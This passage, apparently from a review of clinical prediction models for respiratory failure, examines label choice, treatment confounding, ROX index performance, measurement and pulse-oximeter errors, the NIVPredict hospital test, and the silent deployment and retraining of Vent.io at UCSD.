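| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of recognition as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row the model does no better than chance, and flagging patients at random would give the same PPV of 5%. In 85% of stays with sepsis, staff had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. This is a severe test, because predictions early in a stay rest on less data and a lactate order does not always mean that someone suspects sepsis. But the middle row is closest to how developers usually report such models, and it overstates what the model could add to the staff's own judgement.

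Developers of respiratory models could do the same, for example by counting only predictions made before staff ordered an arterial blood sample or raised the patient's oxygen. Clinicians would have to choose these signs of concern, because they know which orders are routine in their unit and which ones staff place when they are worried about a patient.

### Warnings that come after the decision

A label can also come too late, because researchers often train models to predict when a patient will meet a formal disease definition, and this may happen only after a doctor would have acted. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, showed 153 clinicians at three medical centres written versions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before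 the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that many models use as their label. A perfectly accurate model that predicted this event four hours ahead would, on average, prompt treatment three hours later than these clinicians wanted it.

There were few cases, all of them sepsis, and decisions on paper have no consequences for the clinician, so the gap at the bedside may be smaller. Respiratory models could have the same problem, since a fixed oxygen ratio such as the Bern group's may not mark the moment when doctors and nurses would want to intervene.

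### When treatment hides the risk

Stored outcomes show what happened to patients under the care they received. Digitale and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could safely receive less care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients' risk low.

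In *Invited Commentary*, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) discuss a general form of this problem that they call treatment drop-in, in which patients start a treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. Suppose that 100 patients have the same worrying measurements, and that 60 would need intubation if left on ordinary oxygen. Staff put all 100 on high-flow oxygen, which halves the risk, so 30 need intubation. A model trained on these records will predict a 30% risk for the next such patient. If a doctor decides against high-flow oxygen because of that prediction, the patient's real risk is 60%.

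The 30% is a correct estimate, but of a different risk from the one in question. *Prediction meets causal inference* distinguishes several meanings of "a patient's risk", including the risk with no treatment, the risk under current standard treatment, and the risk of an event before treatment begins. For many published models, it is unclear which one the developers meant. A doctor deciding whether to start a treatment needs the risk with no treatment, while a manager estimating how many ventilators the unit will need tomorrow is better served by the risk under current standard treatment.

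Using a treatment as the outcome adds a further distortion. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of Covid-19 models, discusses models that predicted "death or intensive care". These models give a high risk both to patients who are about to die and to patients like those doctors had already chosen for intensive care. Using intubation as the outcome creates the same problem. Doctors intubate patients they judge both sick enough and suitable for a ventilator, so a patient who had refused a breathing tube could die of respiratory failure and still count as "not intubated".

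Once a model guides care, its errors can go unnoticed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can lead doctors to treat some patients worse and still rank patients well afterwards. For example, a model will correctly predict poor outcomes for a group of patients who have had poor care in the past. Doctors who reserve scarce ventilators for patients with better prospects will then withhold them from this group, and the predicted poor outcomes will follow. An extubation model could go wrong in a similar way. If staff keep a patient on the ventilator because the model predicted a low chance of success, nobody finds out whether extubation would have succeeded.

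Clinicians can spot such patterns, as they could have with asthma, but removing them from the data takes a different kind of analysis. Sperrin and colleagues describe work that adjusts a model's predictions using the size of a treatment's effect in clinical trials. This method needs a trial of that treatment in patients like those the model is for.

### What the expert panel recommended

The panel of specialists convened by Pearce and colleagues judged the onset and progression of respiratory failure to be the most actionable target for a respiratory model, and the need for a ventilator a critical outcome. They also considered the start of high-flow oxygen or NIV important, especially where it means a move to intensive care. Some hospitals require that move and others treat such patients in intermediate units, a difference that seemed to the panel to reflect local habit rather than evidence.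 A model that predicts "transfer to intensive care" would therefore learn a hospital's bed policy. The panel preferred to follow patients through the whole sequence of support, from ordinary oxygen to high-flow oxygen to the ventilator, because that sequence is similar everywhere.

The 12-to-24-hour window that most members favoured would also let researchers enrol patients in randomized trials of treatments to stop the decline. Few such treatments have been proven. The panel contrasted respiratory failure with sepsis, which has a clearer definition, an established treatment and at least one prediction model that has measurably affected care. Respiratory failure has many causes that need different responses. Partly for this reason, the panel was interested in models that estimate how a patient would fare on high-flow oxygen compared with another therapy, instead of giving a single risk.

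The panel also wanted developers to set alert thresholds with the clinicians who will receive the alerts, so that an alert goes out only at a level of risk those clinicians consider important. That level may differ between hospitals, since a short-staffed unit can respond to fewer false alarms.

These recommendations are expert opinion. The panel did not test whether models built to its specification help patients more than other models do. Its members all work at North American universities, and some develop prediction models.

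### Letting clinicians correct a model's rules

Digitale and colleagues tried expert-augmented machine learning, a more formal way to involve clinicians, to predict successful extubation in children. There are no agreed guidelines for extubating children. Their data covered 1,436 intubations at two children's hospitals in the same academic health system. They trained the model at one hospital, tested it on later patients there, and used the other hospital as an external test.

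Every four hours, the model estimated whether a child would come off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later. The researchers chose this gap because staff are already turning down the ventilator and reducing sedation shortly before an extubation, and a model that picked up those steps would only confirm their plan.

The method first uses ordinary machine learning to build many small decision trees and turn their branches into yes-or-no rules, such as "younger than 10 years and taking fewer than 30 breaths a minute". A regression then gives each rule a weight and drops those that add little, which left 46 of the 96 rules.

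The researchers next showed the 46 rules to 25 clinicians: 12 senior physicians, 7 physicians in specialist training, 4 nurses and 2 respiratory therapists. For each rule, the survey compared the children who met it with the whole training group. The clinicians rated these children's chance of successful extubation in 12 hours on a five-point scale from "much higher" to "much lower". The survey took about 20 minutes.

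The researchers then ranked the rules twice, from the lowest chance of success (1) to the highest (46), once by what had happened to the children in the training data and once by the clinicians' average rating. They scored the disagreement on each rule as

disagreement = (rank in the data − rank by clinicians) / standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings

Dividing the difference between the two rankings by the standard deviation among clinicians gives more weight to rules on which the clinicians agreed. One rule differed by 15 places and had a standard deviation of 0.41, so its absolute score was about 37. Another differed by 22 places, but the clinicians agreed less about it, with a standard deviation of 1.06, so its absolute score was only about 21.

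Finally, the researchers refitted the weights in two ways. The "soft" version kept every rule but shrank the weights of those with high disagreement. The "hard" versions deleted the rules with the highest scores, from 1 rule up to 11.

| Model | AUROC, same hospital | AUROC, other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Soft version | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| 3 rules deleted | 0.814 | 0.799 |
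| 11 rules deleted | 0.808 | 0.796 |

The clinicians' input made the model very slightly worse at the first hospital, as expected, because the original weights already fitted that hospital's data. At the other hospital it helped. The best version gained 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013), or about 7 more pairs of cases ranked correctly in every 1,000. Digitale and colleagues consider this gain unlikely to matter clinically. They also had no third dataset on which to choose how many rules to delete, so the best of the seven versions was selected on the same test data used to measure its performance, and its result is probably slightly too high.

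The individual rules are more instructive than the averages. One rule described children who were deeply unconscious and on low ventilator pressures. In the training data, this group ranked 30th from the bottom of 46, a fairly good chance of success, but clinicians ranked it 4th from the bottom. Digitale and colleagues think the rule reflected an accident of the data. Few developers would have noticed the accident among thousands of records, but a nurse or doctor could judge the rule in under half a minute.

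The clinicians saw the rules only after the researchers had defined the label, so they could not correct it. The label counted every outcome other than successful extubation as negative, including every hour in which nobody tried to extubate the child. As Digitale and colleagues acknowledge, their model mainly predicts when clinicians chose to extubate, which also depends on the time of day and on staffing. Some of the rules depended on whether staff had recorded the child as ineligible for a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT). Training instead only on children whom clinicians chose to extubate would have left too few failed extubations to learn from.

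VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, incorporates clinicians' views earlier, by learning from recorded treatment and from intensive care doctors' stated preferences. A team from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic and two New York institutions published it in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, sets out the results. Patients whose actual care was closer to VentPilot's advice had more days free of the ventilator: 5.0 more among 283 patients in Seoul and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. None of these patients was treated on VentPilot's advice, and doctors may find it easier to keep to standard settings in patients who are doing well. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between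 patients, but some important differences are not recorded. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is the protocol for a study of a similar system that at least follows current patients. However, the study's main measure is how often the advice matches the settings that clinicians chose, so a perfect score would mean that the system had nothing to add.

### When clinicians are wrong

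Expert-augmented learning treats the clinicians' shared opinion as the standard and penalizes a rule most heavily when they all disagree with the data in the same way. If they share a mistaken belief, the method deletes a correct rule. This may have happened in the study. The rule with the highest disagreement score described children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours. None in the training data came off successfully 12 hours later, yet the clinicians rated their chances as good. They may have pictured a child whom doctors had already found ready after half a day, but the rule covered any child who had been on the ventilator that long. But in testing at both hospitals, some children who met the rule did come off the ventilator, so the clinicians were right to doubt a chance of zero.

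Broader evidence also counts against relying on bedside judgement. In adults, written protocols for taking patients off the ventilator have led to better outcomes than clinical judgement alone, though trials in children have not replicated this. Pearce's panel, which put great weight on clinical expertise, conceded that even experienced doctors assess patients incompletely at night or when the unit is full, and may not know about a patient who is getting worse on another ward. In the early results from Bern, models predicted respiratory failure better than the clinicians did.

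A model that only reproduces what good clinicians would do could still be useful where good clinicians are scarce, provided that it does not need an expert's orders as inputs. If a model ever finds a pattern that doctors have missed, the pattern will at first look like an error to them. Deleting every rule that surprises a panel of clinicians would therefore remove such discoveries along with the rules that arose by accident.

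Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest taking a second look when a doctor and a model disagree. If a doctor's orders imply a low risk of a clot in the lung, but a model that reads the scan gives a high risk, one of the two assessments is wrong, and rereading the scan may show which. The Northwestern developers had a similar use in mind for their model's early predictions. An alert could prompt a nurse or respiratory therapist to start an SBT, or the team could weigh the model's probability together with the SBT's result. Either approach would test a prediction that seems premature at the bedside, with little risk to the patient, although some patients who pass an SBT still need the breathing tube put back. The developers had not yet tried the model in clinical care when they described it.

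## Predicting failure of high-flow oxygen and mask ventilation: when bedside measurements are wrong

High-flow oxygen and non-invasive ventilation (NIV) spare many patients a breathing tube. When they fail, the patient still needs intubation, and the delay may have done harm. If staff knew within a few hours that treatment was likely to fail, they could watch the patient more closely, change the settings or intubate sooner. Several groups have built models to predict failure, and each has to outperform a calculation that a nurse can do on a phone.

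### The ROX index

The ROX index combines oxygen saturation, inhaled oxygen and breathing rate. At 12 hours, a score below 3.85 indicates a high risk that high-flow oxygen will fail, and a score above 4.88 indicates a low risk. Scores in between are inconclusive. Yau, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of the ROX index in predicting high flow nasal cannula failure*, note that the index's developers advised measuring patients with these scores again later.

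*The ROX index as a predictor of high-flow nasal cannula outcome* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 13 studies with 1,751 pneumonia patients and found a pooled AUROC of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.84). This probably slightly overstates how well the index would work in a hospital, which has to choose the measurement time and cut-off in advance. Where a study had measured ROX several times in the first 12 hours, the reviewers used the time at which it worked best. Each study had also picked the cut-off that best separated its own patients, and these ranged from 2.7 to 5.99.

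ROX is least accurate early on, when a warning would be most useful. *Predictive Value of Respiratory Parameters for Non-invasive Ventilation Failure* reports that the AUROC in ROX's original validation was 0.679 at 2 hours and 0.759 at 12 hours. Yau and colleagues found the same trend across studies of Covid-19 patients, with the AUROC rising from 0.754 for measurements taken between 2 and 6 hours to 0.821 for those taken between 12 and 24 hours.

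### A prediction after two hours

Yu, Saffaran and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models compared with current clinical indices to predict the outcome*, tried to predict failure of high-flow oxygen at two hours better than existing indices do. They used records of 184 patients on high-flow oxygen in the respiratory ICU at the University Hospital of Modena. Treatment failed in 68 of them (37%), meaning that within 24 hours they needed NIV or intubation, or died. Each patient had measurements from around the start of treatment and from two hours later.

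The researchers compared several kinds of model, including logistic regression, single decision trees and large sets of trees. The best was a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that most cleanly separates two groups of patients. For external validation they used 567 patients, 127 of whom had treatment failure. Most came from RENOVATE, a randomized trial that compared high-flow oxygen with NIV at 33 Brazilian hospitals, and 57 came from two American databases.

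In Modena, the SVM had an AUROC of 0.87 and ROX had 0.85, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. In the external patients, the AUROCs were 0.79 and 0.74. Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these, but by a standard approximation, a sample of this size leaves each uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction, as much as the gap between them. Because both methods were tested on the same patients, the difference is somewhat more certain than those margins suggest, but the SVM's real advantage could still be much smaller than 0.05.

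At the chosen cut-offs, the SVM caught 73% of failures and correctly predicted success in 73% of the patients who did well, while ROX caught 79% of failures and correctly predicted 60% of successes. Among the 567 patients, ROX therefore caught about 7 more failures but raised about 57 more false alarms. A clinician who considers a missed failure more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm would prefer ROX at these cut-offs, even though its overall accuracy was lower (64% against 73%).

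The external results also show where the model's advantage came from.

| Measurements used | AUROC, SVM | AUROC, ROX |
|---|---|---|
| Start of treatment only | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Two hours later only | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.79 | not applicable |

Given a single set of measurements, the SVM did no better than ROX. It outperformed ROX only when it had both sets and could use the change between them. The change in ROX over the two hours was a poor predictor by itself, but a simple formula combining the early and late readings would have been a stronger baseline than a single ROX score.

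Arterial blood samples seemed to improve prediction. A version of the SVM that used them had an AUROC of 0.82 in external validation, although only 57 patients had the required samples at the required times, and treatment failed in 19 of them. In a separate group of 427 patients, *Real-time prediction of HFNC treatment failure in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure* found that adding blood gas results improved a model based on non-invasive measurements by 0.104.

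Some tests in this field include too few patients to distinguish good models from bad ones. *Prediction of high-flow nasal cannula failure in COVID-19 acute hypoxemic respiratory failure* describes a three-variable model with an AUROC of 0.71 in the 89 patients used to build it and 0.91 in 22 later patients. Models rarely improve that much on new patients, so chance is the most likely explanation.

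### When the breathing rate is wrong

After two hours of treatment, the median oxygen saturation in Modena was 94% both in patients whose treatment later failed and in those whose treatment succeeded. Staff had presumably turned up the oxygen until the saturation was acceptable. The patients whose treatment failed needed more oxygen (a median of 63% against 46%) and were breathing faster (28 breaths a minute against 21).

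The breathing rate is also the measurement most open to human error. Staff often count breaths for 30 seconds and double the result. Suppose a patient has a saturation of 92% on 70% oxygen and takes 30 breaths a minute. The ROX index is (92 / 0.70) / 30, or 4.38, which is in the grey zone. If the nurse counts 12 breaths in the half-minute instead of 15, the recorded rate is 24 and the index rises to 5.48, which places the patient in the low-risk group although their condition hasn't changed. Missing two breaths would have the same effect, since a rate of 26 gives 5.05.

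Yu, Saffaran and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effect of heart and respiratory rate measurement errors*, tested how such errors affect predictions across many patients. This time they trained on the Brazilian data (596 patients, 140 failures) and tested externally on the Modena and American databases (241 patients, 85 failures). Their main model was TabPFN, a neural network for small tables of data that its developers had already trained on many artificial datasets. To make a prediction, it processes the training patients' records together with the new patient's and infers the pattern, much as a chatbot picks up a task from a few examples.

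To make the errors realistic, the researchers took them from earlier measurement studies. In one study of 25 acutely ill adults, the errors in 30-second breath counts had an average interquartile range of 3.4 breaths a minute. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these errors, drew random values from it and used them to alter each patient's recorded respiratory rate, with larger errors at faster rates. They drew again if the result was implausible (below 5 or above 60 breaths a minute). They altered heart rates in a similar way, using errors from 15-second pulse counts. They repeated the process many times, with errors in both the training and the test data.

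| Method | Brazil, as recorded | Brazil, errors added | External, as recorded | External, errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| TabPFN with blood gases | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| ROX after 1–2 hours | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

These AUROCs barely moved. The table gives little support to Yu and colleagues' conclusion that TabPFN was more sensitive to the errors than ROX, which they based on a statistical test that found a significant change for TabPFN and none for ROX. Both methods lost 0.02 in the Brazilian data, and TabPFN appeared to improve in the external data. Random errors should not improve predictions. Noise in the training data can sometimes stop a model from relying too heavily on one input, but the two confidence intervals (0.81 to 0.87 and 0.82 to 0.89) overlap so much that chance could also explain the rise. The journal released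 these figures in an unedited manuscript.

ROX's AUROC may stay steady despite errors in the breathing rate because its ranking of patients depends less on that rate than its formula suggests. In the earlier study's external test, saturation divided by inhaled oxygen, which omits the breathing rate, had an AUROC of 0.72 at two hours, against 0.74 for ROX. But a steady AUROC does not mean that individuals, such as the patient in the example above, are judged correctly. Errors that move some patients up the ranking and others down can leave the AUROC almost unchanged and still falsely reassure staff about patients near a cut-off.

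A model that uses changes in breathing rate has a further weakness, because the difference between two counts contains the errors of both. If the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, an interquartile range of 3.4 in each count becomes 3.4 × √2, or about 4.8, in the difference. In the Brazilian data, the median change was a fall of 1 breath a minute in patients who did well and zero in those who failed. A typical counting error would obscure a difference that small in any one patient.

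The simulation probably understates the problem in some respects. The recorded rates already contained any mistakes staff had made, so the "as recorded" columns do not show how the methods would perform on perfect measurements. The researchers also had no data to simulate errors in oxygen saturation or inhaled oxygen. They found that counting for longer, two minutes for breathing and 30 seconds for the pulse, made all the methods more stable. Staff on a busy ward may not manage that for every patient, but a wearable sensor could.

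### Pulse oximeters and race

Unlike miscounted breaths, which can affect anyone, errors in oxygen saturation are more common in some groups of patients, because a pulse oximeter shines light through the skin and skin colour affects the reading. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within 10 minutes in 24,504 American Covid-19 patients. The oximeter read between 92% and 96% at least once when true saturation was below 88% in 18.3% of Black patients, 20.9% of Hispanic patients and 13.0% of White patients.

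Such errors may delay care. In *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer*, Black and mixed-race Covid-19 patients took 3.9 more breaths a minute than White patients when they moved to intensive care, and Indian and Pakistani patients took 3.1 more, after adjustment for age and other factors. Oximeter readings were the same across the groups, but arterial samples showed less oxygen in the patients with darker skin. These findings are consistent with staff waiting longer because the oximeter readings looked reassuring, although the data cannot prove it.

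Yang, Gregory and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Differences in Accuracy of Predictive Models for High-Flow Nasal Cannula Failure*, looked for a similar gap in a prediction model. They used records of 984 Covid-19 patients on high-flow oxygen at four Emory University hospitals in Atlanta, 32.2% of whom were intubated or died within seven days. They trained models on the first 594 admissions and tested them on the next 390. The best model, a set of decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.616 for ROX. Its AUROC was 0.808 in White patients but 0.663 in Black patients, a statistically significant difference that a hospital would miss if it checked only the overall figure.

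Yang and colleagues' results suggest two possible causes of the gap, and both could contribute. The gap shrank, and was no longer statistically significant, among patients who had arterial blood gas results. This would be expected if faulty oximeter readings caused part of the gap, since an arterial sample measures oxygen directly. However, patients who have these samples may differ from the rest, and any difference is harder to detect in a smaller group. The gap also shrank when the model predicted death alone, which suggests that the outcome label contributes to it. Doctors decide whom to intubate, and if they decide differently for Black and White patients, the recorded outcome means something different in each group.

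An oximeter error has little direct effect on the ROX index. If the patient in the earlier example had a true saturation of 88%, the index would be 4.19 instead of 4.38. The error may have a larger effect through the oxygen setting. Suppose staff aim for a reading of 92% and would give 70% oxygen if the oximeter were accurate. If it reads too high, they may give only 60%, and the index becomes (92 / 0.60) / 30, or 5.11. A model that relies on the oxygen setting would then predict a lower risk because the patient was getting too little oxygen.

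Leaving race out of a model does not solve this. *Bias in vital signs?* trained models to identify patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The AUROC was 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with saturations measured from an arterial line, so the oximeter adds information about ethnicity that a model could use without anyone noticing. Pearce and colleagues suggest measuring skin pigment with a light sensor and adjusting the reading, or using methods that do not depend on skin colour, such as measuring exhaled gases. Developers can at least report accuracy separately for each group. The two high-flow studies by Yu's team do not do this for race in their main results.

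### NIVPredict and its hospital test

The same team has tested one of its models in a hospital. *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict* (Yu, Saffaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a web tool that uses TabPFN to predict whether NIV will fail, defined as intubation or death within seven days. The team trained it on 665 patients from the RENOVATE trial, and NIV failed in 254 of them. The 665 included patients with low oxygen and patients with a build-up of carbon dioxide from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways.

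Using a phone, tablet or laptop, a clinician enters measurements from before NIV and from one to two hours after it began. These include blood gases, breathing rate, ventilator pressures and SAPS II, a general score of how ill the patient is. The clinician also enters whether the patient is in intensive care or on a ward, which partly reflects the staff's judgement and the hospital's bed policy. The tool then displays a prediction of success or failure with a confidence score.

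The team compared it with the updated HACOR score, which combines heart rate, blood acidity, consciousness, oxygenation and breathing rate with the patient's diagnoses and a measure of organ failure.

| Test | Patients (failures) | AUROC, NIVPredict | AUROC, updated HACOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, Brazil | 665 (254) | 0.793 | 0.717 |
| External, patients with a HACOR score | 269 (132) | 0.781 | 0.709 |
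| Hospital test, United Kingdom | 57 (15) | 0.858 | 0.693 |

In the full external group of 422 patients from Italy, Spain and the United States, the tool's AUROC was 0.772. The comparison in the last row puts HACOR at a disadvantage, because its developers designed it for patients with low oxygen, and most of the British patients had COPD or a related carbon dioxide problem. SAPS II alone had an AUROC of 0.717 in the British group, higher than HACOR's.

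The hospital test ran from December 2024 to November 2025 at the University Hospitals of North Midlands. The tool caught 13 of the 15 failures and raised 7 false alarms among the 42 patients who did well, for a PPV of 65%. With so few failures, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 60% and 98%. Yu and colleagues warn that the case mix may have made prediction easier. Doctors at this hospital often intubate the riskiest patients without trying NIV, and only 14 of the 57 patients were in intensive care.

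The team concludes that the test confirmed the tool's usability. Clinicians entered the data themselves and evidently saw the prediction, since it appears on the same screen. But the main text doesn't report usability scores, how long data entry took, how often people mistyped a value, or what the clinicians thought of the predictions. It also doesn't state whether the people using the tool were treating those patients, or whether the output came in time to influence a decision. If it did come in time, the accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because acting on a prediction can make it come true or make a correct warning look false. The test had no comparison group, and the researchers list their reliance on retrospective data as a limitation.

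The team deliberately set no risk threshold for action, leaving each clinician to decide how much confidence to require. When the researchers kept only the 51 predictions made with more than 60% confidence, accuracy rose from 84% to 90%. The published percentages imply that the other six were all predictions of failure, and that four were false alarms in patients who did well on NIV. Ignoring all six would have avoided those false alarms but missed two real failures.

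## VentNet and Vent.io in San Diego: a model run silently on live patients

NIVPredict works only if a clinician types in the patient's measurements. Vent.io, a model from the University of California San Diego (UCSD), takes them from the hospital's electronic records. Every hour, it calculates the risk that an intensive care patient will need a ventilator within 24 hours. In January 2024 its developers ran it in silent mode for a month, in one of the first published tests of such a model on live data.

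### VentNet, the first version

Vent.io grew out of VentNet, which the same group built during the Covid-19 pandemic. Hospitals feared running out of ventilators, and staff wanted to avoid last-minute intubations, which are risky for the patient and could expose everyone in the room to the virus. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Prospective Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained VentNet on 18,528 intensive care patients at UCSD, 805 of whom went on a ventilator. The model is a small neural network that uses 40 routine items, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age, along with the latest change in each measurement.

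The developers dated the start of ventilation to the first time staff recorded both an inhaled oxygen fraction and a PEEP, the pressure a ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath. They counted only ventilation that lasted at least 24 hours or ended in death. They also excluded everyone who received noninvasive ventilation (NIV), although these patients are among the most likely to need a breathing tube.

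VentNet had an AUROC of 0.895 at UCSD and 0.882 in 3,888 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, without retraining. The ROX index scored 0.738 and 0.782, but its developers designed it for pneumonia patients on high-flow oxygen, so testing it in a general intensive care population puts it at a disadvantage. VentNet's AUROC was 0.950 for predictions 6 hours ahead and 0.845 for predictions 48 hours ahead. The scoring was lenient in that it did not penalize alarms up to 72 hours before ventilation, even when the model was supposed to predict the next 24 hours.

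The "prospective validation" in the paper's title refers to a test on 428 Covid-19 patients whose data the team collected in early 2020, after the training period. VentNet did not run live. The AUROCs were 0.92 and above, but only 69 of these patients went on a ventilator. In 2024 the group listed a lack of prospective validation among VentNet's limitations.

### What the developers changed

VentNet learned from a yes-or-no label. A patient whose oxygen fell dangerously low but who recovered without a tube counted the same as one who never had trouble breathing. For Vent.io, Lam, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Development, deployment, and continuous monitoring of a machine learning model*, replaced this label with a scale of severity. Lu and Nemati (2026), in *Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction*, give its five levels:

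| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | P/F ratio above 200 and up to 300 |
| 2 | P/F ratio of 200 or less |
| 3 | Ventilation for up to 24 hours |
| 4 | Ventilation for up to 24 hours and a P/F ratio of 200 or less |
| 5 | Ventilation for more than 24 hours |

The scale also has cut-offs for oxygen saturation divided by inhaled oxygen. Levels 1 and 2 let the model learn from patients whose lungs were failing even when no doctor decided to intubate. But in testing, only levels 3 and above count as events, so the accuracy figures measure how well the model predicts that staff will put a patient on a ventilator.

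The developers also added 16 laboratory measurements, 12 categories of medication, 62 long-term conditions and the components of two general illness scores. For each vital sign and laboratory result, the model receives the average over the past 72 hours, the latest change and the time since the last measurement. It has 292 inputs in all. The team hoped that the additions would help the model work at other hospitals and help clinicians find something they could treat.

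The gain at UCSD was small. Across ten splits of the data, Vent.io's median AUROC was 0.897, against 0.886 for VentNet. VentNet's median and interquartile range are identical to those published in 2021, so they probably come from the earlier patients and the narrower definition of ventilation. If so, the comparison cannot show how much the new inputs helped.

VentNet's developers had set its cut-off to catch 80% of events. In response to feedback from clinicians, the Vent.io team accepted a sensitivity of 60% in exchange for fewer false alarms.

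### How the live system works

Every hour, a cloud-based program requests data on each patient in UCSD's ICUs through FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. If a measurement has no new value, the program carries the old one forward for up to 24 hours and then substitutes an average. The model calculates a risk, and the program writes it into the patient's record. In the full design, a high risk then triggers an alert to the nurse, but in silent mode it does not.

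Predictions begin four hours after a patient enters the ICU and stop when the patient goes on a ventilator or leaves. The developers excluded patients with a do-not-resuscitate order and those who arrived on a ventilator. They also discarded the 24 hours before and after any surgery, so that routine ventilation for an operation would not count as respiratory failure. That is reasonable in an evaluation, but clinicians cannot foresee emergency surgery a day ahead, so a live system would issue some alerts during hours that the test left out.

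### The silent month

The test covered 276 ICU stays, and 16 of these patients (5.8%) went on a ventilator.

| Test | Stays (ventilated) | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD, stored records | 26,045 (1,330) | 0.908 | 60% | 81% | 17% |
| UCSD, silent mode | 276 (16) | 0.908 | 63% | 85% | 24% |
| MIMIC-IV, unchanged model | 35,534 (5,459) | 0.73 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

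The first row gives the size of the whole development dataset and the result from the best of the ten splits, so its AUROC slightly overstates the model's performance. MIMIC-IV is a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital.

Accuracy seems to have held up in live use, but 16 events are too few to be sure. The model's sensitivity was 63%, or about 10 of the 16 events, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 82%. Even if it had caught 13 of the 16 (81%), the interval would have been about 57% to 93%. The specificity is much more certain, with an interval of about 80% to 89%, because it is based on the 260 patients who did not need a ventilator.

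The published figures also contain two oddities. The reported sensitivity of 63.2% doesn't match any whole number of patients out of 16, but it does fit 12 out of 19. The AUROC for the silent month is identical to the one for stored records, and it appears in the results section only for the stored records. Neither would change the overall conclusion, but both make the live result harder to check.

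The alert load looks manageable. The specificity implies that the model wrongly flagged about 39 patients in the month. Even counting the correct flags, staff would have seen fewer than two newly flagged patients a day. The number of alerts could be higher, since the model can alert again for the same patient after six hours.

Lead time is a bigger problem. Half of the ventilated patients went on the ventilator within 15 hours of entering the ICU. Because the first prediction comes at four hours, these patients could have had at most 11 hours' warning, less than the 12 to 24 hours the expert panel preferred. Lam and colleagues do not report the actual lead times.

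The UCSD team also showed that its program could collect data and produce scores during normal hospital operation, though the paper gives no figures for late data or failed predictions. The test was silent, so it provided no evidence of how nurses would respond to an alert.

### When the model is retrained

The developers of Vent.io wrote a predetermined change control plan, which specifies the changes they plan to make to the model, how they will make them and how they will check the results. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends such plans for medical software that will change after release.

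At a hospital already using Vent.io, the program calculates the AUROC over a rolling one-month window. If the AUROC falls below 0.85, the developers fine-tune the model by continuing its training on the previous four months of data. A new hospital supplies at least five months of past data before the model goes live. If the AUROC on these data is too low, the developers fine-tune the model on 80% of them, test it on the other 20%, and deploy it only if it passes.

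MIMIC-IV was used to simulate deployment at a new hospital. The model's initial AUROC of 0.73 was well below the required minimum, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.873. Fine-tuning on a quarter of the available training data was enough to meet the minimum.

The initial drop may have had several causes. MIMIC-IV lacks ventilation measurements from ordinary wards, so the developers could not exclude patients who had gone on a ventilator there before reaching the ICU. This probably helps explain why 15.4% of the MIMIC-IV patients counted as ventilated, compared with 5.1% at UCSD. Fine-tuning on such data improves the AUROC partly by teaching the model how the database records ventilation. The use of medication data may also have contributed. The Bern group found that its model transferred poorly to Amsterdam when it used drug data, and VentNet, which had no drug data, lost almost no accuracy in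 Boston. Lam and colleagues did not test Vent.io without its medication inputs.

The monthly check, like the silent test, has too few events to estimate the AUROC precisely. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.908 from 16 events has a 95% interval of about 0.81 to nearly 1, which includes the 0.85 limit. With 16 events a month, a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would fail the check by chance about one month in six, and a model that had declined to 0.80 would pass nearly one month in four. A longer window would give fewer wrong results but take longer to detect a real decline.

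Retraining at UCSD would also use much less data than the rehearsal did. If the team divided MIMIC-IV in the planned 80/20 proportions, a quarter of the training data contained about 7,100 stays, with about 1,100 ventilated patients. Four months at UCSD's January rate would provide about 1,100 stays, with about 64 ventilated patients.

### Later tests

In *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Lu and Nemati (2025) tested a network with Vent.io's design on 1,835 stays from the first half of 2024. They anonymized the hospital, but the dates of its training data match UCSD's. The network's AUROC was 0.840, just under the limit for retraining. Because the network was newly trained, this result does not directly measure the deployed model's performance, but it is based on 104 events instead of 16.

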